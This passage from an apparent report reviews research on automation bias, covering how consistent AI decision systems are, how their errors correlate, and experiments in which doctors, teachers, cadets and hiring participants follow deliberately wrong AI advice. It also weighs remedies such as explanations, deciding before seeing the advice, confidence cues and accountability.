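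*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found that physicians' answers varied far more than most language models' repeated answers. It put the same clinical decisions to 12 models, ten times each, and to 25 physicians. It measured disagreement with entropy, which is 0 when all the answers to a yes-or-no question match and 1 when they split evenly. The median was 0 for 11 of the 12 models and 0.855 for the physicians, which corresponds to a split of 18 to 7. The study compares each model with itself but physicians with one another, so it does not show how often a single physician would change their mind. For a patient, however, the relevant comparison may well be between one system and whichever doctor is on duty.

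Running the same text again is also an easy test for a model to pass. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that the model Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdicts but strongly tended to favour an answer because of its position, so swapping the order could change the verdict. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), which tested decisions on consumer complaints, argues that auditors need to measure how much wording, option order and repetition change the result. Otherwise they may mistake arbitrary variation for discrimination against people who write in a certain way.

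Emotional appeals seem to sway models less than people. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), irrelevant emotional stories barely changed models' decisions on loans, medical priority and academic appeals. The effect was about a hundred times smaller than the usual effect of framing on people. The human figure came from earlier research, not from people judging the same cases, but a gap that large is unlikely to disappear in a direct comparison. This supports part of the claim that automated systems are hard to sway, at least by emotional appeals.

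*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four that test the same skill with different details. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. To pass a group, a model had to answer each of the four questions correctly on all four tries, and the same five models passed 86% of the groups on average.

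If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall was systematic error, from questions that a model got wrong on every run, and the other half was noise, from questions that it sometimes got right.

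The exam allows only a loose comparison between models and people. Individual human raters got 91% of the original questions right, less than the best models on one try, but the raters were not asked to answer the same question four times. The selection of questions also affected both scores. Kelly and colleagues kept questions that at least one model had failed and that at least three of four people had solved. Before they removed the questions that people found hard, the raters' accuracy was 80%.

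### The same error everywhere

An average error rate does not show how errors are distributed across people. Suppose applicants with good credit each apply to five banks for a loan, and each bank wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the banks' loan officers err independently, only one applicant in 100,000 will be rejected by all five. If the banks all use the same automated system, it will make the same mistake each time, and one in ten will be rejected by all five. Each bank's accuracy is the same in both cases, so comparing accuracy would not reveal the difference.

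Human decision-makers share training, habits and prejudices, so their errors aren't independent. The number of people whom every loan officer rejects therefore lies somewhere between what independent errors and identical errors would produce. Loan officers still vary enough that a second application is often worth making.

Using several AI systems restores only some of that variety. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that models from different families gave similar answers to questions of legal interpretation, while people disagreed much more. In the essay study, at least two of the three models chose the same degree band for over 99% of scripts. OpRaise found that all three models pulled marks towards the middle, so averaging their marks did not remove the effect. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed one question, although they rarely failed the other three questions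 in its group.

Differences in leniency among judges also helped Kleinberg and colleagues check their model, because they could see what happened to risky defendants whom lenient judges had released. If one system made every bail decision with a single threshold, everyone above it would be detained, and later researchers could not find out whether the system had been wrong about them. An agency could keep some of this information by releasing a few of these people at random, but that would be hard to defend to the victim if one of them committed a crime.

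One advantage of a shared error is that, after somebody notices it, a single update can correct it in every office at once.

### When people dispute the label

Every comparison in this section measures agreement with a label. Whether a defendant missed a court date is rarely in dispute. An arrest is a weaker label, because it depends on the police as well as the person. Suppose that 30% of released defendants reoffend in each of two districts. Police catch two thirds of the reoffenders in one district and one third in the other, so 20% and 10% of released defendants are arrested again. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate people in the first district as twice as risky on average, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. Measured against arrests, it will also be more accurate than any judge who correctly treats the two districts alike.

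The problem is worse when the label is a human judgment. OpRaise treats the official mark as correct, though it acknowledges that the mark is an imperfect measure of an essay's quality. Suppose the official marker chooses the deserved band 70% of the time. A system that always chose the deserved band would appear to get 30% of essays wrong, and a system that copied the marker's preference for a certain style could score higher. The test therefore cannot distinguish a system that marks badly from one that marks better than the official marker.

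For some decisions, no later event shows whether the human or the automated system was right. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026), experts and language models decided whether people should receive disability benefits, and the experts granted them slightly more often. Whether the experts were too generous or the models too strict depends on how much help a disabled person is entitled to, which is for legislators and courts to decide.

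## Experiments in which operators receive wrong advice

Researchers who write the advice themselves mostly avoid disputes about the label. They choose cases with a known answer, make some of the recommendations wrong on purpose and record what people do with them. Participants usually believe the recommendations come from an AI system, but in many of these experiments they come from a list of answers the researchers wrote beforehand.

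### What to compare wrong advice with

Because people also make mistakes without advice, each experiment needs a comparison. Suppose that caseworkers in the invented benefits office judge the same kind of difficult file in four conditions:

| What the caseworkers see | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 70% |
| A correct recommendation from the system | 90% |
| A wrong recommendation from the system | 40% |
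| The same wrong recommendation from a colleague | 45% |

Caseworkers do 30 points worse with a wrong recommendation from the system than with no recommendation. They do 50 points worse than with a correct one, but 20 of those points are the help that a correct recommendation would have given them. Only 5 points depend on the advice coming from a machine. A study can report any of these figures as the effect of wrong advice, so readers who rank studies by the size of the loss will often be comparing different quantities.

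Following wrong advice is clearly an error if participants can see the right answer, but it may not be if they have no way to check the advice.

### From flight simulators to mammograms

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students fly a simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Some of the students also had an automated aid that told them when a gauge needed attention. They knew the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. On a few occasions the aid failed to report something that the gauges showed. Students with the aid missed 41% of these events (omission errors), whereas students with only the gauges missed 3%. On other occasions the aid told the students to act although the gauges showed no need to, and they obeyed 65% of the time (commission errors).

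The omission result is hard to dismiss because the comparison group did the same job almost perfectly without the aid. The commission rate has no equivalent baseline, since people without the aid could not receive a false instruction.

Later experiments found similar behaviour among doctors. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, 50 general practitioners judged pictures of skin lesions with advice from a fictitious AI tool. Correct advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%. When the advice was wrong, only 10% of the doctors correctly disagreed with the tool's diagnosis.

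The best-known medical experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, gives the results:

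| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced readers got four in five images right when the suggestions were correct, but only one in five when they were wrong. This 60-point drop combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so an employer who tested them only on those images would not have seen how much their accuracy differed when the suggestions were wrong.

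Sánchez also describes an experiment on omission errors in the same field. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. This study does have an unaided baseline, although it is small and the researchers chose a set of cases with unusually many AI errors. Much like Skitka's students, the readers missed more when an aid failed to alert them than when they had no aid.

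### Recent trials with doctors

The earlier experiments used simple outputs such as an alert or a rating. A chatbot also gives reasons, and a fluent explanation might make a wrong answer more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a test of this with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual sources. Half the physicians received error-free suggestions. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six patients.

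Three doctors scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free suggestions and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free suggestions and 76.1% with flawed ones.

The 14-point loss is an average over all six patients. If the flawed suggestions did not lower scores on the three patients with sound advice, the physicians lost an average of about 28 points on the other three. Consulting the chatbot was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group did so. The loss was therefore probably larger among physicians who consulted it.

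Qazi and colleagues had no group that worked without AI. Like the mammography study, their trial therefore cannot show whether wrong advice made physicians perform worse than they would have alone, or whether they only lacked the help of correct advice. Sánchez adds that the trial had no untrained group either. Physicians made the errors despite 20 hours of training, but they might have made more without it.

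Two 2026 studies tested pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 readings, 2.3% of those done with AI, which makes the trial closer to normal work than most experiments. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of these readings and was correct in 26. Some of the 93 diagnoses would have been wrong without the AI, since cases the software gets wrong are often hard for people too. In 477 readings, a pathologist was wrong without the AI and right with it, so the assistance did much more good than harm overall.

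*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested trained pathology experts under four conditions in an online experiment. The AI's recommendations anchored the experts' estimates, pulling them towards the recommended values. The experts relied on the AI more under time pressure and when they felt more confident in their decisions, so an operator's confidence is a poor sign that they have checked the advice. More experienced professionals relied on the AI less.

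The mammography study also found that experience made participants less likely to follow wrong advice, though even experienced participants sometimes did. However, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) found in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* that more experienced dermatologists trusted an AI less, which made them less likely to follow it whether it was right or wrong.

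### Hiring recommendations that favour one group

Discrimination is harder to spot than the wrong advice about particular patients used in medical experiments, because each recommendation may be defensible even when the pattern is not. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Washington study of this problem with 528 paid online participants. For each job, participants read a description and five men's résumés, then chose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white and two were from another group (Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant), and the researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, with a work history for a different job. Unless participants picked him, they had to favour one group by two to one.

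Each participant first chose without recommendations and then saw simulated AI recommendations with different degrees of bias. For well-paid jobs, the chance that participants chose more white than non-white candidates was as follows:

| AI recommendations | Majority of white candidates chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% |
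| Recommend both white candidates only | 90% |
| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 25% |
| Recommend both non-white candidates only | 9% |

The researchers set the moderate bias in favour of white candidates to the rate at which three real language models had preferred them in a simulated screening, and participants reproduced that rate almost exactly. The effect was also strong for poorly paid jobs and occurred whichever group the AI favoured, so the recommendations had not simply made people feel free to express an existing prejudice. Participants who said the recommendations were of poor quality were still influenced when the AI recommended only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs.

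The four main candidates were about equally good, so these figures do not show that participants ignored evidence. A participant who had to leave out one of four suitable people could reasonably use the recommendation as a tie-breaker, and doing so did not harm the imaginary employer. But ties and near-ties are common among job applicants who pass a first check, and in these cases a small systematic error in the software can decide who gets an interview. When participants saw no recommendations, their preferences varied and they chose the groups at roughly equal rates overall, but when the system was biased, most favored the same group.

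An employer would also learn little by counting overrides in this experiment, because a participant who accepted both recommended candidates on a shortlist without reading all the résumés can't be distinguished from one who read them all and agreed. The employer could see the bias only by adding up the choices by race.

### Operators who change their minds too little

In other experiments, people barely used the advice. Küper and colleagues asked 223 German dermatologists to judge 24 sets of images of skin lesions. The dermatologists placed a slider somewhere between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant", saw an AI's rating and could then move the slider. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate but not which 5 of its 24 ratings were wrong. On average, their accuracy rose by one percentage point, to 65%. If they had copied the AI every time, they would have scored 79%.

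Dermatologists switched to the right answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) in which their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. They abandoned a right first answer in 82 of the 569 cases (14%) in which the AI was wrong. If anything, wrong advice was slightly more persuasive than right advice. Accuracy still rose slightly because right advice was almost four times as common.

The same data can make these dermatologists look too ready to accept the AI's advice or too reluctant to change their own answers. The AI was wrong in 1,115 cases, and the final answer was also wrong in 625 of them, an over-reliance rate of 56%. But in 543 of those 625 cases, the dermatologist had already been wrong before seeing the advice. A researcher who recorded only final decisions could have published the 56% as evidence of strong automation bias.

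The scoring may understate how much the dermatologists used correct advice. An answer between 41 and 60 on the 100-point slider counted as wrong, so someone who moved from 10 to 50 on a malignant lesion after good advice did not count as corrected. The weight of advice would reflect such a move, but it averaged only about 0.1. The result is also specific to this setting. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, a 2020 survey, dermatologists who had misclassified an image switched to the AI's correct answer in 46% of cases.

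Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked for automation bias in future army officers. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which everyone could check the recommendation against a guide.

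Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier trials with advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. These shares include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, the researchers' statistical model gives 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Both groups resisted most of the wrong advice, and cadets made this mistake less than half as often as the public by either measure.

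Both groups also appear to have rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues treat as algorithm aversion. This figure is much less reliable because it counts everyone who did not switch, and so seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice. The advice was correct in roughly half of the trials, so 45% of all trials would mean that nine in ten people who received correct advice rejected it. Many of them more likely kept their answer because they agreed with the advice than because they were averse to it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the system from other reasons for keeping an answer, such as confidence.

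The gap between cadets and the public has several possible causes. In the practice rounds, the public identified 52% of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, while the cadets identified 77%. Someone who is guessing loses little by following advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. But they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and students who choose a military academy differ from other young people before any training begins. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may have made the cadets more careful, but this comparison cannot establish that.

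### Whether it matters that a machine gave the advice

The medical researchers Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people regardless of who supplies it. A false diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter might have misled the physicians in Qazi's trial as much as one from ChatGPT did. If so, these trials have measured how people respond to bad advice in general, and calling the result automation bias attributes too much of it to the machine.

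The objection requires separating two claims. Weak automation bias means that wrong automated advice leads people to worse decisions than they would make without it. Strong automation bias means that they follow it more than identical advice from a person. An experiment with an unaided baseline can show the weak form. To show the strong form, researchers must keep the advice the same and change only its stated source.

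*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was too harsh for some teachers, whose exercise had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the rest, whose exercise had only one and deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI grader, and then asked what mark the teacher would give.

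When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.6 points if it came from an AI. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label increased this gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the averages were 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI. This difference could easily be chance, but its margin of error also includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. When the researchers analysed both versions together, however, the label had a significantly larger effect for harsh marks.

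These results are evidence of strong automation bias in one direction only, and they also support much of the objection. The suggested mark was three points off in every case. Teachers who thought a colleague had been too harsh still left almost half of that error uncorrected, and the AI label added comparatively little to the remaining error. The experiment had no group without a suggested mark, so some of the remaining error may reflect how strictly these teachers grade anyway.

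Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of a competent grader. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence for the effect, because they asked about the grader's ability only after the teachers had given their own marks, and teachers on average rated the human grader as more able in both versions. The teachers left the AI's harsh marks partly uncorrected even though they were slightly opposed to letting AI grade students.

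The other comparisons that vary only the source of the advice support the position of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. Kahn and colleagues found no significant difference between advice from an AI and from a human analyst, among either cadets or the public. Cadets did switch nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. The evidence for the strong form of automation bias therefore rests mainly on harsh marks in Greek schools, while the evidence for the weak form comes from many kinds of work.

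Neither form is exactly the same as relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants. Suppose a caseworker cannot check a recommendation, and her colleague is right 80% of the time and the system 95%. She should follow the system more often, but in an experiment that changed only the label, doing so would count as strong automation bias. If the system were right only 60% of the time and she trusted it as much as her colleague, she would be relying on it too much, but the same experiment would show no bias. This defence does not apply to the Greek teachers, who could work out the correct mark by counting the right answers.

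Weak automation bias is enough to stop the payments of a claimant such as Ana, so it makes little difference to her whether a colleague would have misled the caseworker just as badly.

### Planted errors and real ones

Researchers plant far more wrong advice than a system in use would normally produce, because they need enough of it to measure its effect. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) is an extreme example. In this pilot study, 59 nurses and 9 physicians each received recommendations for 21 fictitious patients, and the recommendations were wrong for 11 of them. After every decision, the clinicians learned whether the recommendation had been right, and gained or lost points. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations, and rejected 16.5% of the right ones.

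| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Choudhury and colleagues | 52% | Accepted 50% of wrong recommendations |
| Qazi and colleagues | 50% in the group with errors | Scored 14 points lower than the group with error-free advice |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% after the first ten images | Rated 20% to 46% of wrongly labelled images correctly |
| Küper and colleagues | 21% | Abandoned 14% of right first answers after wrong advice |
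| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | 2.3% in the subset analysed | Gave the same wrong diagnosis in 78% of those readings |

The high error rates in these experiments exaggerate the overall harm from wrong advice. In the mammography study, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and inexperienced readers judged about 62% of the 40 test images correctly. If only 2% of the suggestions had been wrong and the readers had reacted the same way, they would have been correct about 78% of the time. Sánchez similarly argues that the study shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but does not estimate the effect in routine screening.

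For each individual error, however, the bias may be in the opposite direction. People who meet a mistake in every second or third case have good reason to become suspicious, especially if they receive feedback, whereas research on rare targets and older research on automation suggest that people check less after seeing hundreds of correct outputs. The pathologists, who received wrong advice least often of the groups in the table, also did worst when they received it. This does not prove that rarity was the cause, since the tasks differ and hard cases may explain part of the result.

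Frequent errors in the advice also make human reviewers look more useful. At the acceptance rates that Choudhury and colleagues recorded, clinicians turned recommendations that were 48% accurate into decisions that were 66% accurate. At the same rates, they would turn recommendations that were 95% accurate into decisions that were 82% accurate, mostly by rejecting good advice.

Choudhury and colleagues also asked the clinicians how much they trusted each recommendation before they learned whether it was right. Trust in the wrong recommendations was about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale. The clinicians evidently suspected that something was wrong, but often not strongly enough to reject the advice. A survey of their trust would have been more reassuring than their decisions were.

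Few participants in any of these experiments had much reason to care about the result. The dermatologists were unpaid volunteers, the Greek teachers earned a €0.50 donation to charity for completing the survey, and the cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course. In the hiring experiment, participants chose the plainly unqualified candidate in 15% of the original trials, which the researchers excluded. People who skim résumés for a small payment may rely on recommendations more than recruiters who will have to work with the person they hire.

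However, real stakes can make people either more or less likely to rely on a system. A radiologist who could miss a patient's cancer has a strong reason to look carefully, but may also fear having to explain why the hospital's software was ignored. In real work, people also get tired and have other cases waiting, and the pathology experts relied on AI more when they were short of time. In an experiment with 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report* describes, participants corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra work. An experiment that lets people reject a recommendation with one click leaves out this extra work, which in the benefits office includes writing down a reason for every override.

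## Experiments on ways to reduce automation bias

A good remedy makes operators reject more wrong advice without making them reject more correct advice. If the invented benefits office told its caseworkers to ignore every flag, it would eliminate automation bias but also lose the benefit of the correct flags.

### Explanations of the output

People who can see why a system reached its answer may be able to find mistakes in it. If Ana's caseworker saw "moving date does not match tenancy agreement" next to her score, he could look up the date and find the clerk's typing error, but only if he bothered to check. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, and it found that explanations reduced over-reliance in some situations.

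An explanation can also persuade people who don't check it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI was wrong about two of them. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the AI's prediction.

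| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations increased automation bias, because they made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong. They still produced the largest average gain in accuracy (7.7 points, against 4.8 for the confidence score alone), because the AI was right five times out of six. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, written explanations would remain the better choice until its accuracy fell to about 58%.

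The study also asked 153 primary care physicians to name the skin condition in a photograph, which was a harder task. Wrong AI predictions barely reduced their accuracy, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes expertise as a firewall. But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would appear unaffected. Medical students deferred to the AI more than the physicians did on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise helps.

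Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with the AI's prediction alone. Their accuracy rose by about 26 points, compared with 18 when they were given a written explanation, but that difference could be due to chance.

The format of an explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases, either alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The ranges below depend on whether the explanation was correct.

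| Output | AI's accuracy | Radiologists followed right advice | Radiologists followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short justifications | 65% for the top diagnosis | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI, while the other two formats produced no clear gain. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. Part of the advantage came from the AI being more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but disappeared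 when the researchers kept only the cases that the AI got right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, adding explanations to an AI's predictions raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy rose for 34 of them and fell for 20.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept advice, usually by making them record their own answer first. It is meant to prevent the anchoring that the pathology experts showed. For example, a caseworker could read Ana's payslips before seeing her score, because someone who has already read "83, high risk" may look through them for signs of fraud to confirm it.

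In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several cognitive forcing designs, including one that made people wait for the AI's suggestion. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. On those meals, participants chose correctly 49% of the time without any AI, 8% with ordinary explanations and 27% with cognitive forcing, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

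Forcing also appears to have made people reject good advice. Accuracy over all the meals was almost the same with explanations (56%) and with forcing (57%), which implies that accuracy on the meals the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%. Participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

The Columbia-led study of skin conditions also varied the order: half of the participants saw the AI's prediction before answering, and the rest answered first. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they got every image wrong that the AI got wrong. Seeing the AI's prediction first raised the share of deferential people by an average of 8.4 percentage points among the public, though this could be chance, and by 19 points among physicians who received written explanations. The measure is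 crude because each person saw only about two wrong predictions, and many physicians would have gotten those cases wrong anyway. Everyone answered each case twice, once with the AI's output and once without it, and the accuracy of the second answers did not depend on the order.

### When the AI gets worse

Those experiments used an AI whose accuracy stayed the same. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing with an AI that gradually failed. Their 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call all the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The AI correctly classified 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Before starting, all participants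 read that it had been 96% accurate in validation. Half of them saw the AI's recommendation before listening to each recording. The others listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where the group that decided first was right 52% of the time and the other group 65%. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the people who decided first agreed with the AI 48% of the time. Their initial answers had not become less accurate, so they must have given up right answers after seeing the recommendation. Anyone who had realised that the recommendations were all wrong could have scored 100% by reversing them.

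Only six of the 48 mentioned declining reliability without being prompted, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

The trial is good evidence that deciding first did not protect people from a failing system, but weaker evidence that it harmed them. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the 12.5-point gap in the last block has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Each sound in that block also came with a picture of a different recording, meant as an extra sign of malfunction, and the two groups may have reacted to this differently.

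The Columbia finding can fit with this result because deciding first protects only the initial judgment. The person must still choose what to do when the AI disagrees. Suppose a physician believes that she is right 80% of the time and the AI 96%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right in 86% of cases:

(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) = 0.86

It is then reasonable for her to switch. But if the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%, it is right in only 20% of their disagreements, so switching will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one.

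Recording an answer first may even have increased physicians' self-doubt, because it made each disagreement explicit. As the AI got worse, physicians became less confident in their initial answers, although those answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led physicians to question their own judgment instead of the AI. In the Columbia-led study, the AI stayed about 80% accurate, so people who doubted themselves after a disagreement were more often right to do so.

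Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect a malfunction, for example by tracking changes in how common a diagnosis is. That method would have missed the malfunction in this experiment, because the AI called six recordings abnormal in the first block and seven, six and five in the next three, while its accuracy fell from 90% to zero. A hospital could have detected the problem only if it had confirmed diagnoses for at least some patients.

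### Displayed confidence

A confidence display can show operators which outputs to check most carefully. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested one with 72 physicians who had trained in the use of AI. Each physician assessed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

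Half of the physicians also received a nudge, a cue that influences a choice without restricting it. They first saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and then, for each patient, a numerical accuracy rating with a green, yellow or red light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

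The cues raised scores by 7.6 points on average, or by about 15 points on the three patients with flawed recommendations if the whole gain came from those cases. In the earlier trial by Qazi's group, flawed recommendations lowered the average score by 14 points, so the cues might undo roughly half of the damage. This comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The average gain also doesn't show whether wrong red lights made physicians reject correct advice, since green lights may have helped them accept good recommendations.

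The cues also provided new information, so they could have raised scores without making anyone think harder. A physician who simply followed the light would have scored higher if the three models were usually right. That physician would be relying on one automated output instead of another, although patients would still benefit.

The three models' task was probably easier than it would be in a hospital. Researchers wrote the errors, so there was little reason to expect the models to share them. Language models often make the same mistakes, as in the essay-marking test, and an error they all shared would get a green light.

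Warnings also become less informative when errors are rare. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones:

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Red lights per 1,000 recommendations | Red lights that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the trial | 450 | 89% |
| 2% | 114 | 14% |

Physicians who see six false alarms for every real error may learn to ignore the light. The trial was too short to test this.

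The study also tested the two cues together, so nobody can tell which one helped. The figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy resembles the 96% that participants read in the heart-sound trial, and such a figure can mislead people if the system later deteriorates. A rating for each case might at least change when the output is wrong.

### Training, warnings and accountability

Training should help if people follow wrong advice because they don't know how the system fails. The nudge trial cannot test this because it had no untrained group. According to its registration, as copied on ClinicalTrialsFinder, participants needed at least ten hours of instruction in using a language model. The earlier trial by Qazi's group and the West Point study don't settle the question either.

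In an older and more direct test, Skitka and colleagues (2000) gave some participants in a flight simulation training about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A plausible reason is that trained people can check a wrong instruction, but nothing prompts them to check when the aid stays silent. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias. This is a problem for the EU's AI Act, which relies on operators to stay alert to the bias.

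Accountability relies on motivation rather than knowledge. In another flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The students had gauges that were always right, so a careful student could reject bad advice without also rejecting good advice. A caseworker with an ambiguous file has no such reliable check, and fear of blame could lead him either to accept the advice or to reject it.

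What a caseworker is held accountable for may therefore matter more than the amount of accountability. If he has to write a reason only when he overrides the system, disagreeing with it becomes the riskier choice. If managers also asked for reasons in a random sample of acceptances, he would have to be ready to defend either decision. Schlicker and colleagues add that accountability may need to extend to hospitals and developers. A physician who sees one patient at a time can hardly be blamed for missing a decline that shows up only across many patients.

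### A second reviewer

In the experiment that tested training, Skitka and colleagues also found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, even though the second person had a chance to catch what the first one missed.

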